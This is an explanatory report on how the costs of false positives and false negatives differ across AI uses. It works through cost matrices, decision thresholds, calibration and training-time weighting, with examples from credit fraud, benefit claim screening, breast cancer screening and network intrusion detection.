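# The unequal costs of AI errors across uses, and how organisations should manage them

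## What does it mean for AI errors to have unequal costs?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases. A bank might use it to find fraudulent payments, and a hospital might use it to find moles that may be cancerous. All such systems sometimes flag a case they should have left alone or miss one they should have flagged, and these two mistakes seldom do the same harm. Computer scientists study this problem as cost-sensitive learning, and its basic theory is more than twenty years old.

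A false positive is a flag or an action against something the system should have left alone, such as a harmless network connection or an honest claimant. A false negative is a case the system should have flagged but let through, such as a real intrusion or a fraudulent claim. "Positive" means only that the system reports finding what it looks for, so the labels depend on how someone framed the task. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a CV filter in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). The filter looks for qualified candidates, so a false positive is an unqualified person who gets an interview and a false negative is a good candidate who misses one. If the filter looked for unsuitable candidates instead, the labels would swap but the harm would be the same. When a benefits system looks for claims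 that should not be paid, a wrongly granted benefit is a false negative and a wrongly refused one is a false positive.

The remaining terms are easiest to see in a table of counts. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 cases, 20 of which are the kind it is meant to detect (the numbers are invented).

| | Really positive | Really negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 6 (false positives) | 22 |
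| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 974 | 978 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that really are positive, here 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 22, or 73%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. That is high, but a system that never flagged anything would still be right 980 times, or 98%. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program answering "no melanoma" to everyone could score about as well across the whole population while finding no cancers.

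Accuracy also has the defect of counting all errors equally, even when positives are common. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that most classification algorithms aim for the lowest error rate, and so implicitly assume that all errors cost the same. The usual remedy starts with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each pairing of decision and truth. The cost ratio is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. To find the expected cost of a decision, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The rule is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The costs need not be money. The computer scientist Charles Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

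The rule can recommend acting as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives figures for credit cards. A bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% when it approves an honest one. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudster is worth $20. If a $1,000 purchase has a 10% chance of fraud, approving it loses $82 on average ($100 of expected fraud less $18 of expected earnings), and refusing it loses $16. The bank should refuse, even though nine in ten such purchases are honest. If the purchase is for $50, approving it loses only about $4 on average, compared with $16 for refusing, so the bank should approve it.

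Every cell in the matrix has to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a violation of this rule in a published dataset on German bank loans. Its matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing any customer leaves the bank's money unchanged, so refusals should cost 0, and the 1 should appear as a gain from lending to a good customer. By Elkan's count, a bank with one customer of each type ends up 4 down, and a bank with four good borrowers ends up 4 up. The difference is 8, but the faulty matrix gives 6. The mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should make, because for each type of customer the gap between lending and refusing is the same in both matrices. However, it makes the totals wrong, and comparing the harm done in two uses requires correct totals.

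### Three inequalities

A manager who is told that their organisation's false alarms have a low cost should ask what that cost is being compared with and who bears it. It may be low compared with the cost of a missed case in the same system, or of false alarms in another system. It may also be low for the organisation because someone else bears it.

Within a single use, a false alarm and a missed case can have unequal costs. In Ling and Sheng's example of cancer diagnosis, a false alarm leads to worry and more tests, while a missed tumour can lead to death. A false alarm can also be the worse error, since most people would rather delete some junk mail than have a spam filter hide a job offer. The difference can be expressed as a cost ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), for example, assumes that a missed case of syphilis is 10 to 100 times as costly as unnecessary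 treatment, and uses 30 in its calculations. This ratio alone determines how probable a positive must be to justify a flag, but it doesn't measure the total harm.

Two AI tools with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how they are used. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare two tools that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs on similar public administrative data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of child maltreatment to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate. A false positive can lead to the unjust separation of a family, and a false negative can lead to a child's death. Hello Baby identifies families with newborns who might welcome extra support, which they are free to decline. A false positive there means a family receives information it does not need, and a false negative matters less because the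 county offers basic services to every family. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Hello Baby is useful at moderate performance, while the screening tool needs excellent performance, which the data are unlikely to support.

Suppose, as in the table, that two systems each make 1,000 decisions, with six false positives and four false negatives, so both are 99% accurate. The first monitors a network. Each false alarm takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, say $20, and each missed intrusion costs $1,000 to clean up, so the ten errors cost $4,120. The second screens benefit claims. Each wrongly stopped payment costs a household $3,000 in arrears and debt, and each wrongly paid claim costs the agency $900, so the ten errors cost $21,600, about five times as much.

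If a missed intrusion cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the monitor's total would rise to $40,120 and the ranking would reverse, even though both systems would still be 99% accurate. The mix of errors also matters. At the original prices, ten false alarms would cost the monitor's owner $200, while ten missed intrusions would cost $10,000. An accuracy figure includes neither the prices nor the mix, so nobody can use it to rank the two systems by risk. The ratio between the costs of the two error types is not enough either, because the monitor's ratio would stay at 50 if both types cost a hundred times as much.

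The organisation using an AI system may not bear the full cost of its errors. In the benefit example, $18,000 of the $21,600 falls on households. This is an external cost, meaning a cost to people other than the organisation using the system. An agency that looked only at its own budget would count just $3,600 and judge the benefit screen the safer of the two systems. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how such a gap can shape the system itself. An organisation that must provide a service to everyone it approves has a private reason to refuse people, even where approval would do more good than harm. One that expects many complaints about refusals has a reason to favour approval. For food stamps, the US food aid programme, the paper holds that society should prefer an imperfect system that errs towards paying people who do not qualify over one that errs towards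 turning away people who do.

### What counts as an error

All of this assumes that someone can recognise an error. That assumption mostly holds for a classifier, a system that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, observes that the definition of the task settles what "correct" means. An image classifier, for example, either names the right category or does not. Some cases are still awkward, such as the ICO's example of software that judges whether a social media post is offensive, where the "truth" may be only the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

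A text generator, such as the language model behind a chatbot, does not choose from a fixed list of labels. Its characteristic error is the confident false statement, commonly called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers link this failure to classification through a test in which a model must sort valid statements from errors, half of each. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on that test.

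A text generator can also make two kinds of error, giving a false answer or withholding one it could have given, and the consequences differ. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so an admission of ignorance scores the same as a confident falsehood, and guessing is the better strategy. They propose a stated penalty for wrong answers but acknowledge that their framework does not separate small errors from large ones, even though a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong birthday. Counting false statements also misses some errors because, as the policing paper points out, a summary can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence if it leaves out the one piece of evidence that mattered.

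An agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending a payment or closing an account. It makes an error when it takes a wrong action or fails to act when it should have. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats these errors as false positives and false negatives. The model incurs the cost of a false positive if it acts and the condition for acting turns out to be false, and the cost of a false negative if it holds back and the condition turns out to be true. A model that has been told both costs can still misjudge the probability that the condition is true, or judge it well and then misapply the costs. Models without special training fail even in this simple setting. Because an agent's action may take effect before anybody has looked at it, the cost of a wrong action depends heavily on whether someone can undo it.

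Organisations increasingly run all three kinds of system together, and a mistake can grow as it passes from one to the next. In a benefits office, a classifier might score a claim as suspicious, a text generator might write that up as a fluent case note, and an agent might stop the payment. The policing paper gives a similar example, in which a machine-written incident summary seems like a clerical convenience but matters more once a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The stakes, meaning the size of the harm an error can do, depend on what people do with the output, so they can differ between offices using the same software.

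### Two cases: benefit decisions and intrusion detection

Wrongly flagging a benefit claim can do more harm than wrongly flagging a card payment. In December 2020, California's unemployment agency hired Thomson Reuters to give existing claims a "fraud score". According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The 2022-23 Budget*, the agency then suspended 1.1 million claims without advance notice, and at least 600,000 of them were legitimate. At most 45% of the suspensions were therefore correct. Thomson Reuters also sells fraud detection to banks and shops, where, according to Saxena and colleagues, the software can freeze a payment until a professional has reviewed it. An hour's hold on a card payment is a nuisance for a shopper, but a claimant whose unemployment benefit has stopped may have no other income.

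Network intrusion detection is a contrasting case. The software examines traffic on a computer network and flags connections for security analysts to review. In *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*, Howe, Morin and colleagues give the example of an attack that costs a company $10,000 if it succeeds and an alert that costs $20 to review, a ratio of 500 to 1. At those costs, a company that reviews 200 false alarms in the course of catching one attack is still $6,000 better off. When they tuned detectors for cost instead of accuracy, costs fell by 59% on average while accuracy fell by 1.25%, so the cheaper detectors made more mistakes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume a ratio of 10 to 1 for the same kind of work, which suggests that these costs are known only roughly.

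The claim that intrusion detection is low-stakes, unlike benefit decisions, needs to be tested. The US standards agency NIST offers some support for it in *Framing Risk* (2023), which suggests that AI systems which interact only with other computers, and learn from non-sensitive data, "may call for lower initial prioritization". It adds that such systems can still have later consequences for safety or society. Intrusion detection seems low-stakes mainly because a false alarm costs only $20, but the operational networks that Howe and colleagues have in mind run refineries, power plants and water treatment works, where a missed attack can affect people who have never heard of the software.

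## How should the cost of each error change the point at which a system acts?

Most classifiers give each case a probability, such as a 12% chance that a payment is fraudulent. An organisation then needs a decision threshold, the probability above which the system flags the case or acts on it. Common software defaults to 50%, which is right only if both kinds of error cost the same. If the costs differ, the correct threshold can be calculated from them with simple algebra.

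### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a case is a mistake only if the case is really negative, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is really positive, so the expected cost of not flagging is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

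(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Dividing the top and bottom by C_FP turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so the threshold depends only on the ratio.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | False alarms worth accepting to catch one more positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
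| 500 | 0.2% | 500 |

The last row uses the ratio from the intrusion detection example. The right-hand column describes cases exactly at the threshold. Cases above it are positive more often, so precision across all flags will be higher. If false alarms are the worse error, the threshold rises above 50%, reaching 91% at a ratio of one tenth. At high ratios the threshold is close to 1 divided by the ratio, so a manager who is unsure whether the ratio is 250 or 500 won't know whether to act at 0.4% or 0.2%.

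Correct decisions often have costs or benefits too. An analyst spends time on a real intrusion as well as on a false alarm, and a bank earns money from a good loan. Elkan gives a general formula that covers all four outcomes. If C_TP is the cost of a correct flag and C_TN the cost of correctly leaving a case alone, then

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

C_FP − C_TN is the extra cost of getting a negative case wrong, and C_FN − C_TP is the extra cost of getting a positive case wrong. In Elkan's credit card example, the threshold is 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase and 23% for a $50 one, so a 10% chance of fraud was enough to refuse the first purchase but not the second.

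Elkan calls a cost matrix reasonable if a wrong decision always costs more than the right one, so that C_FP exceeds C_TN and C_FN exceeds C_TP. If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to flag everything, and if only the second fails, it is to flag nothing. Neither policy needs a classifier. If checking a payment costs €10, for example, a €5 fraud breaks the second condition because catching it costs more than letting it through. The formula also assumes that the system has only two options, but many systems can refer a case to a person, which has its own cost.

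### The German loans

In the German credit dataset, lending to a bad borrower costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1, so the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6, or 16.7%. For an applicant with a 20% chance of default, lending costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average and refusing costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The bank should refuse, even though four in five such applicants would repay. At a 10% chance, lending costs 0.5 and refusing costs 0.9, so it should lend. Elkan's corrected matrix gives the same threshold.

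The choice of threshold can determine whether a classifier is worth using. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, trains a standard classifier on these loans and tests it on 250 applicants it had not seen, 75 of them bad. With the default threshold of 50%, the classifier's errors cost 232 units. Refusing all 250 applicants would have cost only 175, one for each good applicant, so a bank using the default would have done better with no classifier. After a search for the threshold with the lowest cost, the same classifier's errors cost 134.

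A comment in their code gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5. This easy mistake comes from dividing one cost by the other instead of by the sum of the two. A threshold of 1/5 would be correct if refusing a bad borrower cost the bank as much as refusing a good one.

The search, however, gave a threshold of 2%, far from either fraction. When the developers repeated it on the data they had used to train the model, they got 28%, which they attributed to overfitting. They meant that the result fitted the quirks of those cases. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 2% and 16.7%, because there were only 750 training cases. The other likely cause is that the classifier's probabilities were wrong.

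### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match observed frequencies. About 20% of the cases given a 20% probability should turn out positive. Suppose a bank's model gives a 5% probability of default to a group of applicants of whom 20% will default. Even with the right threshold, the bank wrongly lends to them and loses an average of 1 unit per applicant, when refusing them would have cost 0.8.

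A model can be badly calibrated and still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed those already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model gave these an average probability of 61.7% but solved nine (10.3%). Someone who applied a 50% threshold would have attempted all 87 and expected about 54 solutions. However, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking figure is rough because there were so few successes, but a mathematician with limited time could use the probabilities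 to choose where to start.

Overconfidence also varies with the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score will not correct it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age. On average, they put the chance of being within a year of the truth at 34.2%, but only 9.6% of their guesses were that close. An organisation that checks calibration on easy cases can't assume the result will hold on hard ones.

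A model's probabilities also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is not. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones. For example, a model might learn from data in which half the cases were positive and then be used where 2% are. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which become 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, a probability of 15.5%. At a cost ratio of 5, the system should not act on this case despite its score of 90%. The correction assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed.

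Engineers often create this mismatch deliberately when positives are rare, by rebalancing the training data to give the model more to learn from. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on five datasets. The error was 5.2 percentage points with no rebalancing, 6.1 when Liu added synthetic positives and 18.6 when Liu discarded negatives. On the German loans, discarding negatives raised it from 9.3 to 18.1. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, it rose from 0.8 to 39.5, though a control experiment suggested that this was mostly because only about 50 training cases remained. A common measure of performance on the rare class improved under every kind of rebalancing, so a team that watched only that measure would not have noticed the worse calibration.

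The usual repair is recalibration. The team sets aside some cases with known outcomes, compares the scores with what happened, and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. In Liu's tests, this cut the calibration error of the models trained with synthetic positives from 6.1 points to 2.1, and the models ranked cases almost as well as before. Liu's results may also help explain the 2% threshold for the German loans. Gradient boosting, the type of model that the scikit-learn developers used, had a calibration error of 8.2 points before any rebalancing, compared with 2.3 for a random forest, another common type.

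Another option is to leave the probabilities as they are and search for the cutoff score with the lowest total cost on cases kept out of training. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this method "thresholding", and Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. However, the search has to be repeated whenever the costs change, and as the German loans show, the results can vary widely when the dataset is small.

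### Costs that change from case to case

A single cost ratio is a simplification when some missed cases cost far more than others. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost of missing a fraudulent bank transfer at the amount transferred. Investigating a flagged transfer and contacting the customer has a fixed cost, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent. The general formula then gives a threshold equal to the fixed cost divided by the amount. If an investigation costs €10, the bank should stop a €1,000 transfer when the probability of fraud is above 1%, and a €100 transfer when it is above 10%. Höppner and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could replace the fixed cost of a false positive with one that reflects the trouble caused to the customer, which would raise the threshold.

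Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a software company, tests thresholds that vary with the payment amount on real card payments. The data cover 284,807 payments over two days, 492 of them fraudulent. Probabl assumed that the card operator earns 2% on each honest payment it accepts, loses the full amount plus €20 on each fraud it accepts, and loses €10 on each honest payment it refuses. The best threshold for refusing a payment then falls from about a 33% chance of fraud for the smallest payments to about 2% for the largest. Probabl trained a model on half the data and calculated the profit from several policies on the other half.

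| Policy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
| Model with a 50% threshold | €235,235 |
| Model with the average threshold from the formula (19%) | €236,756 |
| Model with a threshold that varies with the amount | €237,032 |
| Model with a single threshold found by search (3%) | €238,123 |
| Recalibrated model with a threshold that varies with the amount | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge of which payments are fraudulent | €251,032 |

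The varying threshold should do better than the single threshold found by search, but it did worse without recalibration and €465 better with it. The test half contained only 246 frauds, so one or two large ones could have changed which threshold did better. The results are better evidence for abandoning the 50% threshold than for any particular replacement.

Many organisations have no figure for the cost of an error in each case. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose deriving one from how clear-cut the case is. If ten out of ten people call a comment toxic, a wrong label is a clear failure, but if they split six to four, either label is defensible. They weight each error accordingly and report the share of the total possible cost that a model incurs. One model for online comments had an error rate of 5.3% but incurred only 1.8% of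 the possible cost, because most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. For a model that predicted high blood pressure, the figures were 21.7% and 14.8%. Assigning a low cost to errors on borderline cases is reasonable for comments, but a benefit claimant who only just qualifies can lose as much income from a wrongful refusal as one who clearly qualifies.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

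In Probabl's test, perfect knowledge would have earned about €12,400 more than the best policy. Changing the threshold could have earned little of that money, because a threshold only determines how an organisation acts on the predictions its model already makes.

A graph makes the distinction clearer. The vertical axis is the detection rate, the share of real positives that the system flags. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, the share of real negatives that it flags. The system in the first table of this report flagged 16 of 20 positives and 6 of 980 negatives, so it is a point at 80% detection and 0.6% false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more positives and raises more false alarms, so the point moves up and to the right. Plotting the points for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from flagging nothing to flagging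 everything. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random positive has a higher score than a random negative. This is the 71% that Khaitan and colleagues reported.

The scikit-learn developers lowered the bank's costs by moving the threshold for the German loans from 50% to 2%, which put the bank at a different point on the same curve.

The cost ratio and the base rate together determine the best point. Write b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. The expected cost per case is

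b × (1 − D) × C_FN + (1 − b) × F × C_FP

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings more than (1 − b) / (b × cost ratio) extra points of detection. With a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 5, the required gain is 9.8 points. With a ratio of 500, it is only about 0.1 points, so the owner should move much further to the right. The threshold formula did not include the base rate because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

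To catch more positives without more false alarms, an organisation needs a better trade-off curve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such an improvement in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%), compared with 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

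On the graph, the second point lies directly above the first. If radiologists had only become readier to call women back, it would also have moved to the right. The group with AI therefore had the better mix of errors, however many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. The improvement came from the whole procedure, in which radiologists still read the scans. The trial measured only one point for each group, so it doesn't show how the two curves compare elsewhere. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so on that measure the trial showed only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

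### Should the costs go into the training?

All the methods so far apply the costs after a model has learned its probabilities, but engineers often build the costs into training instead. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and engineers can make errors on one class count for more in that loss. For a system with two classes, Elkan showed that dividing the weight of every negative example by the cost ratio makes the usual 50% threshold behave like the cost-based one. But he argued that such changes have little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision tree methods learn, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

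There is now evidence that weighting errors in training can make a model worse even when it is judged by the same weights. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained with errors on one chosen class counted 99 times as much as errors on any other with a model trained without weights, whose probabilities they then adjusted. With two classes, the adjustment turns a probability p for the chosen class into 99p / (99p + (1 − p)), which passes 50% when p passes 1%, the same threshold as for a cost ratio of 99.

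They used chest X-rays and CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. For the X-rays, they gave the extra weight to each of four conditions in turn: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung). They also tried weighting each class by its rarity. For CIFAR, they emphasised the hardest class in each of two versions, cats in one and maple trees in the other. They trained each model five times to separate real differences from chance, and the table gives the averages. Weighted loss measures the error in the probabilities, so lower is better. Classification utility is a weighted score for the final decisions, so higher is better.

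| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
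| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss every time. For pneumonia, the loss fell by 7% and utility rose by about 6%. The worst of the five adjusted pneumonia models had a loss of 0.755, lower than the best of the five weighted models at 0.796. The same was true for every class except infiltration, where the ranges overlapped.

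Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things a model must do in training, which are to learn how probable each condition is and to choose an output based on what it has learned. The 99-to-1 weights are right for choosing the output, but they can reduce how much the loss falls when the model learns the probabilities. Suppose one patient has a 10% probability of pneumonia and another has a 50% probability. With the weights, the best outputs are about 92% and 99%, so telling the patients apart changes the output by only seven points and barely reduces the loss. Without the weights, the best outputs are 10% and 50%, and telling the patients apart reduces the loss much more. The effect can reverse at very low probabilities, where the weights make learning more valuable, so the researchers accept that weighted training could work better on problems where the early learning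 is easy.

Without any adjustment, the unweighted models did significantly worse on the weighted measures than models trained with weights, so the explanation is not simply that unweighted training produces better models. An organisation that ignores the costs altogether therefore gets the worst of the three results.

Decisions improved less than probabilities did. Average utility did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and it rose by only 0.001 for cats, partly because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. The researchers also used each run's best result on the test data during training, which overstates the performance of both methods. They studied image classification with many classes and one severe ratio, and suggest that the problem grows with the complexity of the task. A fraud or benefits screen with two classes and a ratio of 5 might show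 little difference.

Kang and Mussmann tested weighting in a different setting, where costs varied from case to case, and found inconsistent benefits or none. Their result supports the claim that building costs into training is an unreliable way to reduce them, but the stronger claim that it does harm rests mainly on Autor and colleagues' work with images. Even where the two procedures perform equally well, applying the costs after training lets an organisation revise its estimate of an error's cost, or use the same model in two services with different cost ratios, without retraining it.

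## Is intrusion detection really a low-stakes use?

Intrusion detection can be a high-stakes use, because one successful attack can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Attacks are so rare that even a good detector can raise enough false alarms to make analysts miss the real ones. The case for calling it low-stakes rests on the cost of a single false alarm, about $20 of an analyst's time, which is a reasonable estimate for software that only raises alerts.

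### Rare attacks, frequent alarms

Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records show an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Suppose a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records. It still raises ten false alarms a day, so its precision is only two-thirds.

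A weaker detector that catches 70% of the intrusive records is not much worse, with a precision of 58%. The false alarm rate affects precision far more. If the site groups its records into 100,000 events a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even a precision of 50%. Nobody had tested this with security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device at that level.

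Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. However, a target for that rate doesn't reflect the cost of false alarms or missed attacks. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised such targets as incomplete and calculated expected costs instead.

### One day's errors, priced

Ulvila and Gaffney used a 1998 test, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, that simulated the network traffic of an Air Force base. One day of the test had 660,000 sessions, 43 of which were attempted intrusions. They assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and measured all costs in units of one false alarm. For a detector modelled on one from the test, the lowest-cost setting caught 72% of intrusions with a false alarm rate of 0.00015. The table gives the results for that day at this setting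 and at two others that raise fewer alarms.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms | Hits | Misses | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.00002 | 13 | 26 | 17 | 66% | 8,613 |
| 66% | 0.00005 | 33 | 28 | 15 | 46% | 7,343 |
| 72% | 0.00015 | 99 | 31 | 12 | 24% | 6,119 |

(The costs use unrounded counts.)

The noisiest setting has the lowest total loss, although it also has the worst precision, with only about one alarm in four being right. It raises 86 more false alarms than the quietest setting but misses five fewer intrusions, and each miss counts as much as 500 false alarms. With no detector, the 43 intrusions would have caused a loss equal to 21,500 false alarms. The alarms would still be worth answering if there were 15,000 false ones alongside the 31 hits, because precision would be just above 0.2%, the threshold at that 500-to-1 ratio.

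At the lowest-cost setting, false alarms account for 99 units and misses for about 6,000, so judging the stakes by false alarms alone captures less than 2% of the day's loss. The ratio of 500 is illustrative, and the real one depends on what the network does. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and the slower service for users during an investigation as costs of a false alarm. The cost of a miss is the damage the intruder does before discovery, plus the repairs. They note that on a critical system, this damage could include shutting down a power grid.

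### Different attacks, different responses

A single ratio treats every intrusion alike. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) assess each attack separately, using three kinds of cost. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost covers the labour and downtime involved in acting on an alarm, and operating cost is the computing time needed to examine the traffic. They also add a penalty for false alarms that disrupt legitimate users.

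One method scores damage and response in points. Gaining full control of a machine scores 100 for damage, crashing it scores 30 and probing it for weaknesses scores 2. The method then multiplies the scores by the target's importance, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. Responding to a simple probe scores 5, more than the damage, so the system should only log the probe.

A penalty for cutting off legitimate users can make a false alarm cost more than a missed attack, reversing the usual ranking. For a web server, which has an importance of 4, a missed attack that crashes it costs 120 points and responding to a real attack costs 40. A false alarm also costs 40 if staff only investigate. If the response cuts off a legitimate user, Lee and colleagues suggest adding the 120 points for a real attack that took the server offline, which brings the false alarm to 160. Assuming that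 a correct response prevents all the damage, the general threshold formula gives a minimum probability of attack for responding of 33% if staff only investigate and 67% if the response cuts off a legitimate user.

Lee and colleagues tested their rule on data from the 1998 evaluation. Responding only when the damage exceeded the response cost reduced the total cost by about 9% compared with responding to every predicted attack. The model with the lowest error rate, 0.085%, had a slightly higher total cost than a model with an error rate of 0.122%. Lee and colleagues also cut operating costs by 57% to 79% by running quick checks first and more demanding ones only when the quick ones were inconclusive.

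The points are relative, and the researchers warn that putting a money value on every factor is usually misleading. On their scale, losing full control of a machine scores only 2.5 times as high as the lowest-scoring response to it, far below a ratio of 500. The scale is more useful for deciding which attacks deserve a response than for setting an exact threshold.

### What one centre's alerts contained

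Simulated attacks are much more common than real ones. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the records of a security operations centre, the nine-person team that watches the network of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. One of the centre's monitoring tools raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The researchers looked for the cause of each of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

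| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by security testers the centre had hired. The software has worked as designed, but it has flagged something it should have ignored, so a benign trigger has the same consequences as a false positive. Some of the unknown alerts may come from attacks that nobody noticed.

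If 1 alert in 10,000 is tied to a successful attack, investigating every alert is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least about 10,000 times as much as an investigation. At $20 per investigation, a miss would have to cost about $200,000. The centre could not have investigated every alert anyway, because even after automatic blocking had dealt with 45% of them, about 13,800 a day remained, or some 1,500 for each member of staff.

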